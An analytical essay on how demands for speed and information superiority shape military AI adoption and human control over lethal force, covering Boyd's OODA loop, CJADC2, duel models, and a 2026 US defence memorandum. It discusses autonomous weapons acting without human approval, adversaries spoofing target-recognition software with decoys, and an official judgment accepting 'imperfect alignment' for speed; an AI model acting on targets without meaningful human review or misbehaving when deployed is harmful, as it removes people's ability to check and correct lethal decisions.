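# Speed and Information Superiority as Pressures on Military AI and Human Control

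## What do militaries mean by speed of action and information superiority?

A force has speed of action when it can notice something, decide how to respond and act before its opponent reacts. It has information superiority when it gathers, processes and shares information better than its opponent while keeping the opponent from doing the same. Commanders wanted both long before computers existed, but since the 1990s the United States in particular has built much of its military planning around them. Armed forces now seek more of both from artificial intelligence (AI) software that sorts sensor data, drafts plans or, in some weapons, picks the target. This affects human control over the use of force, because a person needs time and reliable information to check a machine's proposal.

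### A launcher that will move in twenty minutes

Suppose a truck carrying a ballistic missile is parked at the edge of a wood, and its crew will drive it away in twenty minutes. An enemy drone passes over and films it. How the drone's side responds depends on its command and control. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, defines command and control as a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. In practice, the term covers the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces. Here they include the drone's radio link, the analyst who watches the video, the officer who may approve a strike and the rules that bind that officer.

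The steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result form the kill chain. US forces usually list six: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Suppose an analyst spots a truck in a clearing that will drive away in twenty minutes. The analyst spends four minutes confirming that it is a launcher and not a fuel tanker, and fixing its position. The report takes three minutes to pass through two headquarters, where staff take six more to compare options, look for civilians nearby and get approval. That leaves seven minutes for the weapon to arrive. A rocket with a flight time of four minutes would arrive in time, but an aircraft ten minutes away would arrive after the truck had left. After the strike, someone still has to check the site again to judge whether it worked.

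The staff compares courses of action, which are proposed plans stating which forces do what, where and when. One is to fire rockets immediately at the position the drone reported. Another is to send the aircraft, whose pilot could take a second look but would probably arrive too late. The staff could also hold fire and let the drone follow the truck to where the other launchers are hidden. This option takes the longest but may be the most valuable, provided nobody expects the missile to be launched in the meantime.

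### Boyd's loop

The best-known account of why speed matters in such a contest comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown fighters in Korea. Boyd described decision-making in conflict as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) traces the idea to air combat, where a pilot who completed the four steps before the opponent gained a decisive edge. Boyd then spent two decades extending it to strategy. The loop differs from the kill chain in that both sides have one. The launcher's crew, for example, may hear the drone, take it for a threat and leave after eight minutes instead of twenty.

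Boyd talked about the OODA loop for some twenty years before drawing it. Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* dates the phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" to the mid-1970s at the latest, and notes that Boyd was still describing a simple sequence of four steps in 1989. The drawing came with his last briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*. In Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), an associate recalls receiving a pencil draft by post in early 1995 and then arguing with Boyd mostly about the arrows inside the orientation box.

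Orientation means making sense of what one sees. The diagram in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* gives it five ingredients: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and analysis and synthesis. Two analysts can therefore interpret the same frame of drone video differently. An analyst who has met inflatable decoys before may suspect one because the truck has left no tyre tracks, while a colleague sees a launcher. Arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" lead from orientation back to observation and directly to action, which means a practised crew can act on what it recognises without a separate decision. Boyd also labelled decision a "hypothesis" and action a "test", so on that reading a commander who orders the strike is testing a guess about what the truck is.

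Speed was only part of Boyd's idea. Price (2024), in *Decision Advantage and Initiative*, cites a 1987 briefing in which Boyd wanted to "enmesh the adversary in a world of uncertainty, doubt, mistrust" and worse, until the adversary could no longer cope with events. A force can do that by acting sooner, but also by acting in ways the opponent does not understand. Price, who teaches at the US Air Force's staff college, finds that current American planning is built around the simplified four-step loop and the assumption that acting faster on fuller information is necessary and inevitable. Price notes that Boyd challenged that assumption.

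### From network-centric warfare to CJADC2

Boyd's ideas contributed to a programme to network a whole force. *Network Centric Warfare* (Cebrowski and Garstka, 1998), published in the US Naval Institute's magazine, argued that forces fight better when a network connects their sensors, commanders and weapons than when each ship or aircraft relies on what it can detect itself. A year later Arthur Cebrowski, a vice admiral and president of the Naval War College, told Congress that information superiority had value only once a force translated it into timely action (*Statement before the House Armed Services Committee*, 1999). He called that translation "speed of command". In his account, a force that achieves it changes the situation early and keeps changing it quickly, which secures its own success and closes off the enemy's alternatives.

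Cebrowski backed this with a graph for one high-quality weapon fired at moving targets. With no command delay, the chance of a hit was still about 0.6 at longer ranges. With a delay of thirteen minutes or more, the chance was so low that the weapon was virtually useless, and Cebrowski told the committee that delays of that length were common. The distance a target can travel during the delay helps explain the drop. A vehicle driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be almost nine kilometres away after thirteen minutes, and if it could have gone in any direction, the area to search is about 235 square kilometres. After one minute, the area is less than 1.5 square kilometres. Because the area grows with the square of the delay, deciding a few minutes sooner can help more than making the weapon more accurate.

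Cebrowski also described an October 1998 exercise in Korea in which the US Navy passed its sensor data directly to Army helicopter units as well as to higher headquarters. The scenario involved hundreds of North Korean special forces boats. He reported that the number of boats that got through unengaged fell by a factor of ten, with 15 per cent fewer forces. However, some of the forces were simulated, and Cebrowski was asking the committee to support more such experiments. Leonhard (2024) criticises the concept for "the deification of speed at the expense of understanding".

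The current American version is called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Joint" means across the armed services, "combined" means with allies, and the domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. CJADC2 is a concept, not a piece of equipment. According to GAO, the Department of Defense set out its goals for the concept in 2019 and added "combined" to the name in 2023. CJADC2 addresses what the department calls the "swivel chair" routine, in which analysts in operations centres read data off several screens and type it into yet another system.

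The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides the work into "sense", "make sense" and "act", which closely resembles Boyd's loop, and aims for US forces to "act inside an adversary's decision cycle". AI is mainly used to "make sense". *Connecting the battlefield* (Mills and Rosario, 2026), written for the US Army, lists sorting data, identifying targets and analysing enemy courses of action among its tasks. The strategy also foresees leaders approving authorities in advance, which an event then triggers. In the launcher case, an officer might decide on Monday, before anyone has seen the truck, that rockets may engage any confirmed launcher in a given valley. A human would still have made the decision, but nobody would need to ask for permission on Tuesday.

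It is unclear how much of this exists. The early slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard the idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. An October 2024 document replaced it with twelve functions, including tracking targets over time and generating courses of action and selecting the best. In April 2025 GAO still found no framework for measuring progress, and staff at several regional and functional commands could not explain how their own projects fitted in. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond ‘fragmented’* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has requested the money to get past what its budget papers call "fragmented" deployments. Staff officers do already use some of the software, such as the Maven Smart System, which processes data ranging from weather to troop locations.

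### Information superiority and decision advantage

*Information Superiority*, a chapter of an older edition of the US Army's field manual FM 3-0, gives the classic American definition of the term as an operational advantage that comes from being able to collect, process and pass on "an uninterrupted flow of information" while exploiting or denying an adversary's ability to do so. Cebrowski held that information should be relevant, accurate and timely, each as close to 100 per cent as possible, and that a force should approach that mark faster than its opponent. No force reaches 100 per cent, and none has to, because the advantage depends on the gap between the two sides, which a force can widen by learning more or by making the enemy know less.

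The US Army has since dropped the term "information superiority", according to a 2024 editor's note in The Lightning Press' *Information Capabilities*, a commercial guide to doctrine. It now uses "information advantage", which the US Army's *Army publishes first doctrinal manual dedicated to information* explains as holding the initiative in understanding the situation, in making decisions and in how relevant actors behave. The change was deliberate. "Superiority" suggests something lasting, whereas an "advantage", according to an essay in War on the Rocks, was meant to be marginal, short-lived and constantly contested.

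Decision advantage is the ability to make and carry out sound decisions before an opponent can respond. Air Force doctrine from 2021, which Price quotes, calls it the product of situational understanding and the ability to exchange information and to make and communicate decisions. Price objects that a decision gives no advantage until somebody acts on it. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, stress that quality matters as well as speed, and add that a careful process can finish after the chance to act has passed.

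A force can have information superiority without decision advantage, and vice versa. If a headquarters knows exactly where an enemy launcher is but cannot reach the officer authorized to approve a strike, it has information superiority over the launcher's crew but no decision advantage. A battery commander who has less information but has the authority to fire may do better.

### In, on and out of the loop

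AI can enter the launcher case in two ways. A decision-support system gives information or recommendations to a person who keeps the formal power to decide. It might flag the truck in the video, estimate when it will leave and rank the three courses of action. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and strike targets without further human action. For example, a drone could fly to the wood, search for launchers and dive at anything it identifies as one. The two systems differ in whether a person still has to act between the machine's selection of a target and the strike, not in how sophisticated the AI is, since the same image-recognition software could run in both.

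People who write about these systems describe the human role by its place relative to a loop, the cycle of selecting and engaging a target. With a human in the loop, the machine strikes only if a person approves, so no strike happens if the operator does nothing. With a human on the loop, the machine strikes unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation, either by design or because the radio link has failed. Even then, people have already chosen the weapon, the area and the kind of target.

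These labels describe a person's position but not how much that person can do there. An officer who gets four seconds and a blurred picture before pressing "approve" still counts as in the loop. Meaningful human control also requires that the person have the information, time and power to change the outcome.

### What an opponent changes

Businesses and hospitals also want quick decisions based on good information, and network-centric warfare borrowed heavily from business. In *War Isn’t A Rational Business*, a reply to the 1998 article, Colonel T. X. Hammes of the US Marine Corps objected to this borrowing. Cebrowski conceded part of the point before Congress. A company tries to know more than its competitor, but armed forces also try to destroy what the other side knows and must protect their own knowledge from the same attack.

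The pace, to begin with, is partly the enemy's to set. A surgeon's deadline comes from the patient's body, which does not speed up because surgeons have. Launcher crews do. Once they learn that rockets arrive within fifteen minutes they will practise leaving in ten, and the force hunting them has to find another five minutes somewhere, perhaps in the six that its staff spent on checking for civilians. (Not every military deadline comes from the enemy. A headquarters that wants a certain number of targets by evening has set one for itself.)

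The enemy also hides and falsifies evidence. Cebrowski expected other countries to respond to long-range precision weapons with cover, deception, stealth and mobility, and warned that "adversaries can control the range of our sensors". The Lightning Press' *Leveraging Information (in Military Operations)* lists manipulating, modifying and destroying an opponent's data among American forces' own methods. Unlike a radiologist working from a poor scan, a targeting analyst has to allow for the possibility that the subject of an image has arranged it to mislead. So does anyone who trains software on pictures of launchers.

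Atlantic Council's *Information fires* (2026) treats disrupting an opponent's command, communications and targeting systems as a critical priority for the US military, and argues that this should start before any war. The 2022 US strategy assumes that opponents will try the same, and tells commanders to train for conditions in which sensing and communications are badly degraded or gone. Contested communications are links that are jammed, cut, intermittent or too slow to rely on. The traditional remedy is mission command, in which subordinates learn what the senior commander wants to achieve and act on it when they cannot ask. A weapon that has lost its link cannot receive new instructions, so it does only what its software and last instructions allow.

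Mistakes kill in both medicine and war, but a doctor is trying to keep the patient alive and usually has the patient's consent. People killed because an analyst mistook a milk tanker for a missile launcher did not consent, and the enemy may have deliberately parked a launcher near them.

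## When does acting sooner win, and who sets the deadline?

Most people who cite Boyd do so for the idea that the faster side wins. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021), which proposes a design for AI-assisted headquarters, states that the opponent who goes through each step of the OODA loop faster will win if all else is equal. All else is seldom equal, because a force that decides faster has usually skipped something, such as a second look at the drone video. Simple arithmetic shows how much it can skip and still have the advantage.

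### Two marksmen

In *Stochastic Duels* ("stochastic" means random), Williams and Ancker (1963) reduced combat to two people, A and B, shooting at each other. Both start with unloaded weapons, have unlimited ammunition and fire until one of them is dead. The time between shots varies at random. A fires an average of rA shots per minute, each with a fixed chance pA of hitting, and rB and pB are the corresponding values for B.

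In the simplest version the shots come entirely at random, so a long pause makes the next shot no more likely. In a very short time dt, A has a chance of rA dt of firing, and of rA pA dt of firing and hitting. B's chance of a hit is rB pB dt. (Both could hit in the same instant, but for a short enough dt that chance is negligible.) When somebody does hit, the chance that it was A is A's share of the total:

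P(A wins) = rA pA / (rA pA + rB pB)

What happened earlier has no bearing on the next instant, so this share never changes and the formula holds for the whole duel.

Suppose A fires twice a minute and B once, and both hit half the time. A averages one hit a minute to B's half, so it wins 1/1.5, or 67 per cent, of duels. A still loses one duel in three despite firing twice as fast. If A doubles its rate to four shots a minute by aiming less carefully, and its accuracy falls to 0.2, it averages 0.8 hits a minute and wins only 0.8/1.3, or 62 per cent, of duels. Doubling the rate helps only if accuracy falls by less than half, so the break-even accuracy is 0.25.

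The original model has no bystanders. Suppose one in twenty of A's shots hits somebody it should not, however fast A fires. The duel lasts 1/(rA pA + rB pB) minutes on average, and multiplying that by A's firing rate gives the average number of shots A fires. A twentieth of those are wrong strikes.

| A's shots per minute | A's accuracy | A wins | Average length | Wrong strikes per 100 duels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
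| 2 | 0.5 | 67% | 40 seconds | 7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 80% | 24 seconds | 8 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 67% | 40 seconds | 13 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 62% | 46 seconds | 15 |

If A can fire faster without losing accuracy, it wins far more often and wrong strikes per duel hardly rise, although wrong strikes per minute of firing double. If its accuracy falls to 0.25, A wins exactly as often as it did when firing slowly, and the duels last as long, but it wrongly hits twice as many people. A commander who counted only victories would miss this increase. The table also favours faster firing by assuming that the share of wrong shots stays at one in twenty. If less careful aiming raised it to one in ten, the last row would show 31 wrong strikes.

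Changing the assumptions can make speed worth more or less. *Stochastic Duels--II* (Williams, 1963) works out a case in which firing is more regular, both sides hit with two shots in three, and A fires twice as fast. A wins 72 per cent of those duels instead of 67. Scarce ammunition makes speed worth less. If A has three rounds and B's supply is unlimited, a formula from *Stochastic Duels with Limited Ammunition Supply* (Ancker, 1963) gives the careful A of the first row a 62 per cent chance of winning, and the hasty A of the last row 39 per cent. An air-defence battery with a few expensive interceptors is in a similar position to A.

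*The Status of Developments in the Theory of Stochastic Duels* (Ancker, 1966) reviews versions of the duel in which one side fires for a while before the other notices. If B gets one minute of unanswered fire, A's chance of winning drops from 67 to 40 per cent, even though A still shoots twice as fast. In this example, seeing the opponent first helps more than doubling the rate of fire, which favours information superiority over speed.

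### What the duel leaves out

According to Ancker's review, the theory covers only the fight itself, after commanders have made their tactical and strategic choices. A and B each already know where the other is and that the other is an enemy. B cannot use a dummy to make A waste rounds, and neither can retreat. The model also includes no penalty to A for a wrong strike. In a war, such a strike may lose A an ally or bring the victims' relatives into the fight, and A's government may have ruled out that risk however good the odds.

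The contestants cannot hold their fire either. Another branch of mathematics studies that choice. In Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Duel*, a player's strategy is the moment at which to shoot. For example, two equally good shots walk towards each other with one bullet each, and their chance of a hit, p, rises from zero to one as they close. Whoever fires and misses will lose, because the other can walk up and shoot at point-blank range. Firing first wins with probability p, and letting the other fire first wins with probability 1 − p. Until p reaches one half, the player who shoots first has the worse chance of winning.

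*Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues, 2023) includes the decision cycle in equations of combat. Each side's cycle is like a hand going round a clock face. A side's fire is most effective when its hand is a quarter-turn ahead of the opponent's, and a half-turn lead is no better than being level. Each side's units must also stay together. If a side's cohesion falls by half, even a quarter-turn lead makes its fire no more effective than that of a united force with no lead. The researchers assumed this relationship between lead and effectiveness, so it is not evidence of how real armies behave. But the model does show that someone can take Boyd's loop seriously enough to express it in mathematics without concluding that faster is always better.

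### Deadlines from the enemy and deadlines from the commander

In the duel, B's bullets make time short. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes two ways people can run out of time. Inherent time scarcity comes from physics or the enemy. A missile-defence crew, for example, has only as long as the missile takes to arrive. Induced time scarcity comes from a force's own commanders, quotas or working pace, as with the headquarters that sets itself a number of targets to reach by evening. The chapter develops the distinction using nuclear early warning and press reports on target review in Gaza.

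If B is a building that can neither shoot back nor leave, rB in the duel formula is zero, and A is certain to hit it eventually at any rate of fire. Working faster only makes the hit come sooner. The number of wrong strikes then depends on accuracy alone. If one shot in twenty goes wrong, A causes ten wrong strikes per hundred targets at an accuracy of 0.5, and 25 at 0.2. A commander who gives up accuracy for speed against such a target therefore causes more wrong strikes without improving the chance of hitting it.

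A stationary weapons store may still supply an attack tomorrow, so many real deadlines are set partly by the enemy and partly by the commander's own side. The commander can estimate what the enemy would do with another hour or another day, but a quota of targets by evening does not depend on that estimate. Rivalry mixes the two kinds of deadline further. Amoroso and colleagues observe that the fear of lagging behind rivals already influences the doctrine of leading military powers. If two forces each shorten their reviews because the other has, each can truthfully attribute its deadline to the enemy, although they created it together.

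Faster software does not always ease a deadline, even an inherent one. Suppose software identifies the missile launcher by the wood in ten seconds instead of the analyst's four minutes, but the analyst then needs three minutes to rule out a decoy. The force has gained only fifty seconds. Amoroso and colleagues make this argument about nuclear warning, where checking the machine's output may take all the time the machine saves. The argument is weaker when a mistake would do little harm. If an interceptor battery fires at a false alarm over open sea, it has probably only wasted an interceptor, so nobody needs to spend three minutes checking first.

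### The case for tempo

Many targets are exposed only briefly, so a delay can mean missing them. Suppose a launcher is exposed for one minute and cannot shoot back. At two shots a minute and an accuracy of 0.5, the chance of hitting it in time is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent. Doubling the rate at the same accuracy raises this to 86 per cent. But at four shots a minute and an accuracy of 0.2, the chance is 55 per cent, so shooting faster can still lower the chance of a hit if accuracy falls too far. Cebrowski's figures on command delay also support acting sooner, in this case at headquarters.

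Speed can also change what the opponent does, which is closer to what Boyd had in mind. RSIS's *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), a commentary by Michael Raska, describes the aim as forcing opponents into a reactive position. The duel formula leaves this out because it holds B's rate fixed. Suppose instead that A's rapid, inaccurate fire forces B to take cover and shoot half as often. A then averages 0.8 hits a minute to B's 0.25 and wins 76 per cent of duels, more than the careful A won. Suppression can more than make up for lost accuracy. Wrong strikes also rise, to about 19 per hundred duels, because the fight lasts longer.

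In Raska's example from Ukraine, AI sifts in seconds through drone footage that might take human operators hours, often letting Ukrainian forces strike before the Russians respond. The commentary gives no figures for how often this succeeds or how often the AI misidentifies objects. Still, sifting footage faster need not reduce accuracy, since without AI the footage often goes unwatched.

Some threats arrive so fast that a person who insisted on approving each shot might be too late. *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026), an essay for the US Army War College, points to Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome, air-defence systems that predict where an incoming threat will be and fire at it automatically. People who object to speed in general have to say what they would do about these systems, and few propose switching them off.

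### Is the OODA loop a good guide?

*Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021) argues that the loop is a poor way to think about what AI is for. Owen Daniels, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, does not object to automation itself. He thinks the loop suits two fighter pilots in similar aircraft, each with a few things to watch. Talk of "outpacing" an enemy's loop assumes that the enemy decides in the same way and on similar information. An insurgent group that plans one bombing a month, for example, has no fast cycle to outrun. A headquarters has many interdependent loops running at different speeds, so speeding up one may only pass its mistakes to the next sooner.

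Daniels also separates speed from timing. A force may run through its own cycle so quickly that it loses track of what the enemy is doing, when it would have done better to wait for the moment of greatest advantage. The walking duellists and the clock hands illustrate the same point. Daniels's doubts about image recognition and the supply of training data date from 2021, and better models have since weakened them, but not the argument about timing.

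Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that the problem is the simplified loop and defends Boyd's own version. Critics have called Boyd's theory unoriginal, pseudoscientific and too abstract to test. Johnson sides with Boyd's defenders, replying that Boyd never meant the theory as a tested model of war and that it works as an analogy for how commanders adapt. Orientation is central to the theory because an observation means little without context. In Johnson's view, software trained on past data lacks that context just when it matters most, since an adversary rarely follows the same rules and often tries to change them.

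On this reading, Boyd himself put limits on speed. Johnson quotes a passage in which Boyd says that cycle time increases with the level of organisation, and that the faster rhythm of the lower levels must fit within the slower rhythm of the higher ones, or the whole loses cohesion. A platoon can decide in seconds, but it would be a mistake to make an army try. Johnson also points out that mission command may itself speed up the cycle. That speed comes from training and trust, and doesn't require AI.

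Advocates of speed reply in two ways. Raska opens with the critics' case, that the fog and friction of war are hard for machine learning to handle, then asks whether AI might improve accuracy and adaptability as well as pace. If it does, A no longer trades accuracy for speed in the duel and moves to the second row of the table, where it wins 80 per cent of the time. Whether AI does improve all three has to be measured task by task. White is more fatalistic, arguing that threats now move faster than human judgment, that armed forces are already fielding systems that go straight from prediction to action, and that whether to call this the evolution of Boyd's loop or its replacement is an academic question. This argument may hold for a missile seconds from impact, but it is much less obvious that it holds for a staff comparing plans for next week.

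### Cheaper prediction, scarcer judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) approach the dispute from economics. They define prediction as filling in missing information from available data, and judgment as deciding what matters and how much. The two are used together, so when AI makes prediction cheaper, demand for judgment should rise, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), lays out the argument in detail.

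Suppose software gives a 92 per cent chance that a truck is a missile launcher. Let V be the value of destroying a launcher and C the harm of destroying a civilian truck. Striking does more good than harm, on average, if 0.92 V is greater than 0.08 C, which means the probability has to exceed C/(V + C). A commander who judges C to be nine times V should strike if the probability is above 90 per cent, and so should strike here. If the commander judges C to be nineteen times V, the threshold is 95 per cent and the commander should hold fire. The software supplies the probability, but the ratio of C to V has to come from somebody's view of what the war is for and what its limits are, which a faster computer does not provide.

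Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether the judgment is easy to define. Logistics and administration meet both conditions, so they suit automation. Strategy and command meet neither, so they stay with people. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but judgments that are hard to define, so people and machines have to share the work. The dangerous combination is a clear goal with poor data, and their example is targeting error. "Destroy the launchers" is easy to write into software, which can make the task look ready for automation when the images are not good enough.

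Their argument also explains how an induced deadline can arise without anybody intending one. If software proposes sixty targets an hour and one officer reviews them, the officer has a minute for each to keep up. The commander can find more officers, let the queue grow or accept the one-minute reviews. Only the last option avoids both extra staff and a backlog, though it may have consequences later.

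Newer AI may even propose a value for C, but somebody with authority still has to accept that value and answer for it. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about the AI of 2020, which mostly classified and forecast, while newer systems draft plans and arguments for them. These added capabilities do narrow the range of tasks that only people can do. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) grants that AI suddenly seemed to be mastering creative writing and software design, but still directs attention to the institutions around the machine.

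Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves offer the better reply. If commanders can state precisely and in advance when to act, a single human judgment can cover many cases, and the machine can apply it at any speed. White builds on much the same idea, describing systems in which a person sets the conditions and the machine acts once its confidence passes a threshold. White would have commanders raise that threshold close to certainty in an unclear crisis and lower it in fast defensive fighting. On this view, people make the judgment earlier, so time pressure at the moment of firing no longer matters much.

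Whether this works depends on how well commanders can foresee the situations in which the machine will act. They can largely do so for rockets falling on a city, because rockets follow known paths and hardly anything harmless flies like one. The launcher by the wood is harder, because its owners can study which features the software detects and reproduce them in a decoy. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that once AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will change the problem. White accepts that an enemy could trick such a system into acting by feeding it false signals. A reader's comment below White's essay calls the confidence score "calcified history", a product of labels and assumptions from months or years before deployment. A score of 92 per cent means that the software was right about 92 times in 100 on cases like those it learned from, but a crew that parks a decoy at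 the edge of the wood is trying to create a different kind of case.

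## Why do defence ministries press for faster AI adoption?

A defence ministry that asks for speed may want its forces to receive new software sooner, or to make decisions faster in battle with whatever software they have. Faster fielding does not necessarily lead to faster decisions. A unit hunting the launcher by the wood could receive a new image-recognition model within a month of its release and still need thirteen minutes to approve a strike, because most of the delay occurs at two headquarters. Frequent updates may even slow the unit temporarily, because its analysts must relearn which mistakes the software makes.

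Officials often conflate fast command with fast fielding. "Speed defines victory in the AI era", Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in January 2026, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. He then promised that the department would match the speed of the American AI industry, which is a matter of fielding. Evidence for the value of one kind of speed is not evidence for the value of the other. Cebrowski's graph of command delay, for instance, does not show that a force needs this month's model instead of last year's.

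### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

The main American text is *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memorandum signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Trump administration has called the Department of Defense the Department of War since September 2025. The memorandum was one of three issued the same day. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the three as an agenda for "wartime‑speed" work on AI, data and innovation.

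Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so speed wins. He tells officials to treat "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables" and to report monthly on deployment velocity and operational cycle time. Adoption rates and deployment velocity measure how fast the military fields AI, while operational cycle time seems closer to the speed of decisions in Boyd's loop. The seven "pace-setting projects" also cover both kinds of speed. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Agent Network is meant to build AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

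The same passage contains the memorandum's most disputed judgment, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how reliably a system does what its developers intend, although in a memorandum it could also mean agreement between departments. If he means it in the researchers' sense, he is accepting some misbehaviour by AI systems in order to have them sooner. The memorandum does not estimate either risk, and it applies the judgment equally to software that drafts emails and software that helps choose targets.

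Hegseth therefore wants the latest commercial models deployed within 30 days of public release, and his orders make this "a primary procurement criterion". By comparison, the department took 18 months to vet the AI company Anthropic for a top-secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Vetting a company differs from testing a model, but 30 days is still little time to find out how a new model fails in military use.

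A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers", along with contracting and hiring. The department's directive on autonomy in weapons is a policy, not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive it too. The board could not waive rules that Congress writes into law, and both armed services committees put provisions on AI governance and model oversight into their versions of the 2026 defence bill, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University.

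The memorandum also requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gives officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Until then, a supplier could forbid certain uses of a model it sold to the department.

Much of this creates induced time scarcity for the people who run the programmes. The department's digital and AI office is to rank projects by speed and impact, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. A programme manager who asks for two more months of testing will fall in that ranking, whether or not any enemy has done anything in the meantime. (To be fair to Hegseth, the memorandum also asks for measures of "mission impact", which could in principle reward a tool that works over one that merely arrived early.)

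The department's actions since then are clearest for the first and last items on the list. GenAI.mil, which gives some three million staff access to commercial models, had already opened in December 2025. The "any lawful use" clause led within weeks to a dispute with Anthropic. Much less is public about the other items. The pace-setting projects were due to give first demonstrations by early July 2026, and a companion memorandum, summarised by the acquisition site AFACPO (2026), ordered a new War Data Platform to enable "faster, better-informed decisions". Demonstrating the projects or building the platform would not show that headquarters now make better decisions.

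### China, Britain and NATO

Chinese planners write about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used throughout weapons, command and logistics, much as computer networks were in the earlier "informationized" warfare. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", and Xi Jinping's report to the 2022 party congress called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Both documents are mainly about fielding the technology, while the concern with decision speed comes from military theorists. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania's survey of their work, found that some expected combat to become too fast for human thought, so that commanders would have to leave much of the decision-making to machines.

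Other Chinese specialists are less confident. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, found defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. Articles by theorists are weak evidence of what China's forces can or cannot do, but these make it harder to assume that Beijing is racing without doubts about safety.

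Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 links faster decisions to faster adoption in a single project, a "digital targeting web" to be delivered in 2027. The web would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons, so that a ship or satellite might find a target and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation might then attack it. The government promised more than £1 billion. The project is meant to speed up decisions and widen the choice of weapons, but its fixed delivery date also puts pressure on the people who have to test the connections.

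NATO has committed to both responsible use of AI and faster adoption. Its revised AI strategy of 2024 keeps six principles of responsible use, including reliability and "governability", meaning that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. In 2025 the alliance bought a version of the Maven Smart System six months after stating the requirement, and called this one of the fastest purchases in its history. The same year, its members agreed to adopt new technology generally within 24 months. That is far slower than Hegseth's thirty days, though updating a model on an existing platform should take less time than introducing a new kind of equipment.

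### The race as a game

All of these governments refer to rivals, and a small game shows why that matters. Two states, A and B, each have a new military AI system that they can either test fully or rush into service. A state that fields its system first gains v, and the state left behind loses v. If both field their systems at the same time, neither gains. A state that rushes loses c through accidents, such as strikes on its own troops. Each cell gives A's result and then B's.

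| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 0, 0 | −v, v − c |
| **A rushes** | v − c, −v | −c, −c |

Suppose v is 5 and c is 2. If B tests, A gets 3 by rushing and 0 by testing. If B rushes, A gets −2 by rushing and −5 by testing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both rush and get −2, although both would get 0 if they both tested. This happens whenever v is greater than c. If c is greater than v, each does better by testing, so both test.

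In the game so far, a rushed system always works. Suppose instead that it gives a lead only with probability q, and otherwise leaves the state no better off than if it had waited. Rushing is then worthwhile only if qv is greater than c, which with these numbers means that the system must work more than 40 per cent of the time. To judge whether it will, the state needs some of the testing that rushing would cut.

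Accidents can also hurt the other side. If each state's rushed system lowers its rival's payoff by a further 4, for example by firing on the rival's patrol aircraft, both states still rush, because neither can avoid the other's accidents by testing its own system. Each now ends with −6, which is worse than falling behind a rival whose system had no accidents.

### What are v and c worth?

In the game, v is the value of having a system some months before the opponent, which is narrower than the value of having it at all. Raska's example of AI sifting drone footage in Ukraine concerns the value of having it at all. A six-month lead matters in combat only if there is combat in those six months. For a state with a 4 per cent chance of war in any year, the chance of that is about one in fifty. A state already at war is certain to be able to use the lead in combat, which helps explain why Ukraine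 fields systems that a peacetime ministry would still be testing. The United States was also fighting for part of 2026. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to interfere with the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

States also act on what they believe about a rival, and they can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, many Americans were convinced that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, US intelligence put the Soviet total at 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. AI is harder to count than missiles because satellites cannot photograph a model or show whether anyone has tested it.

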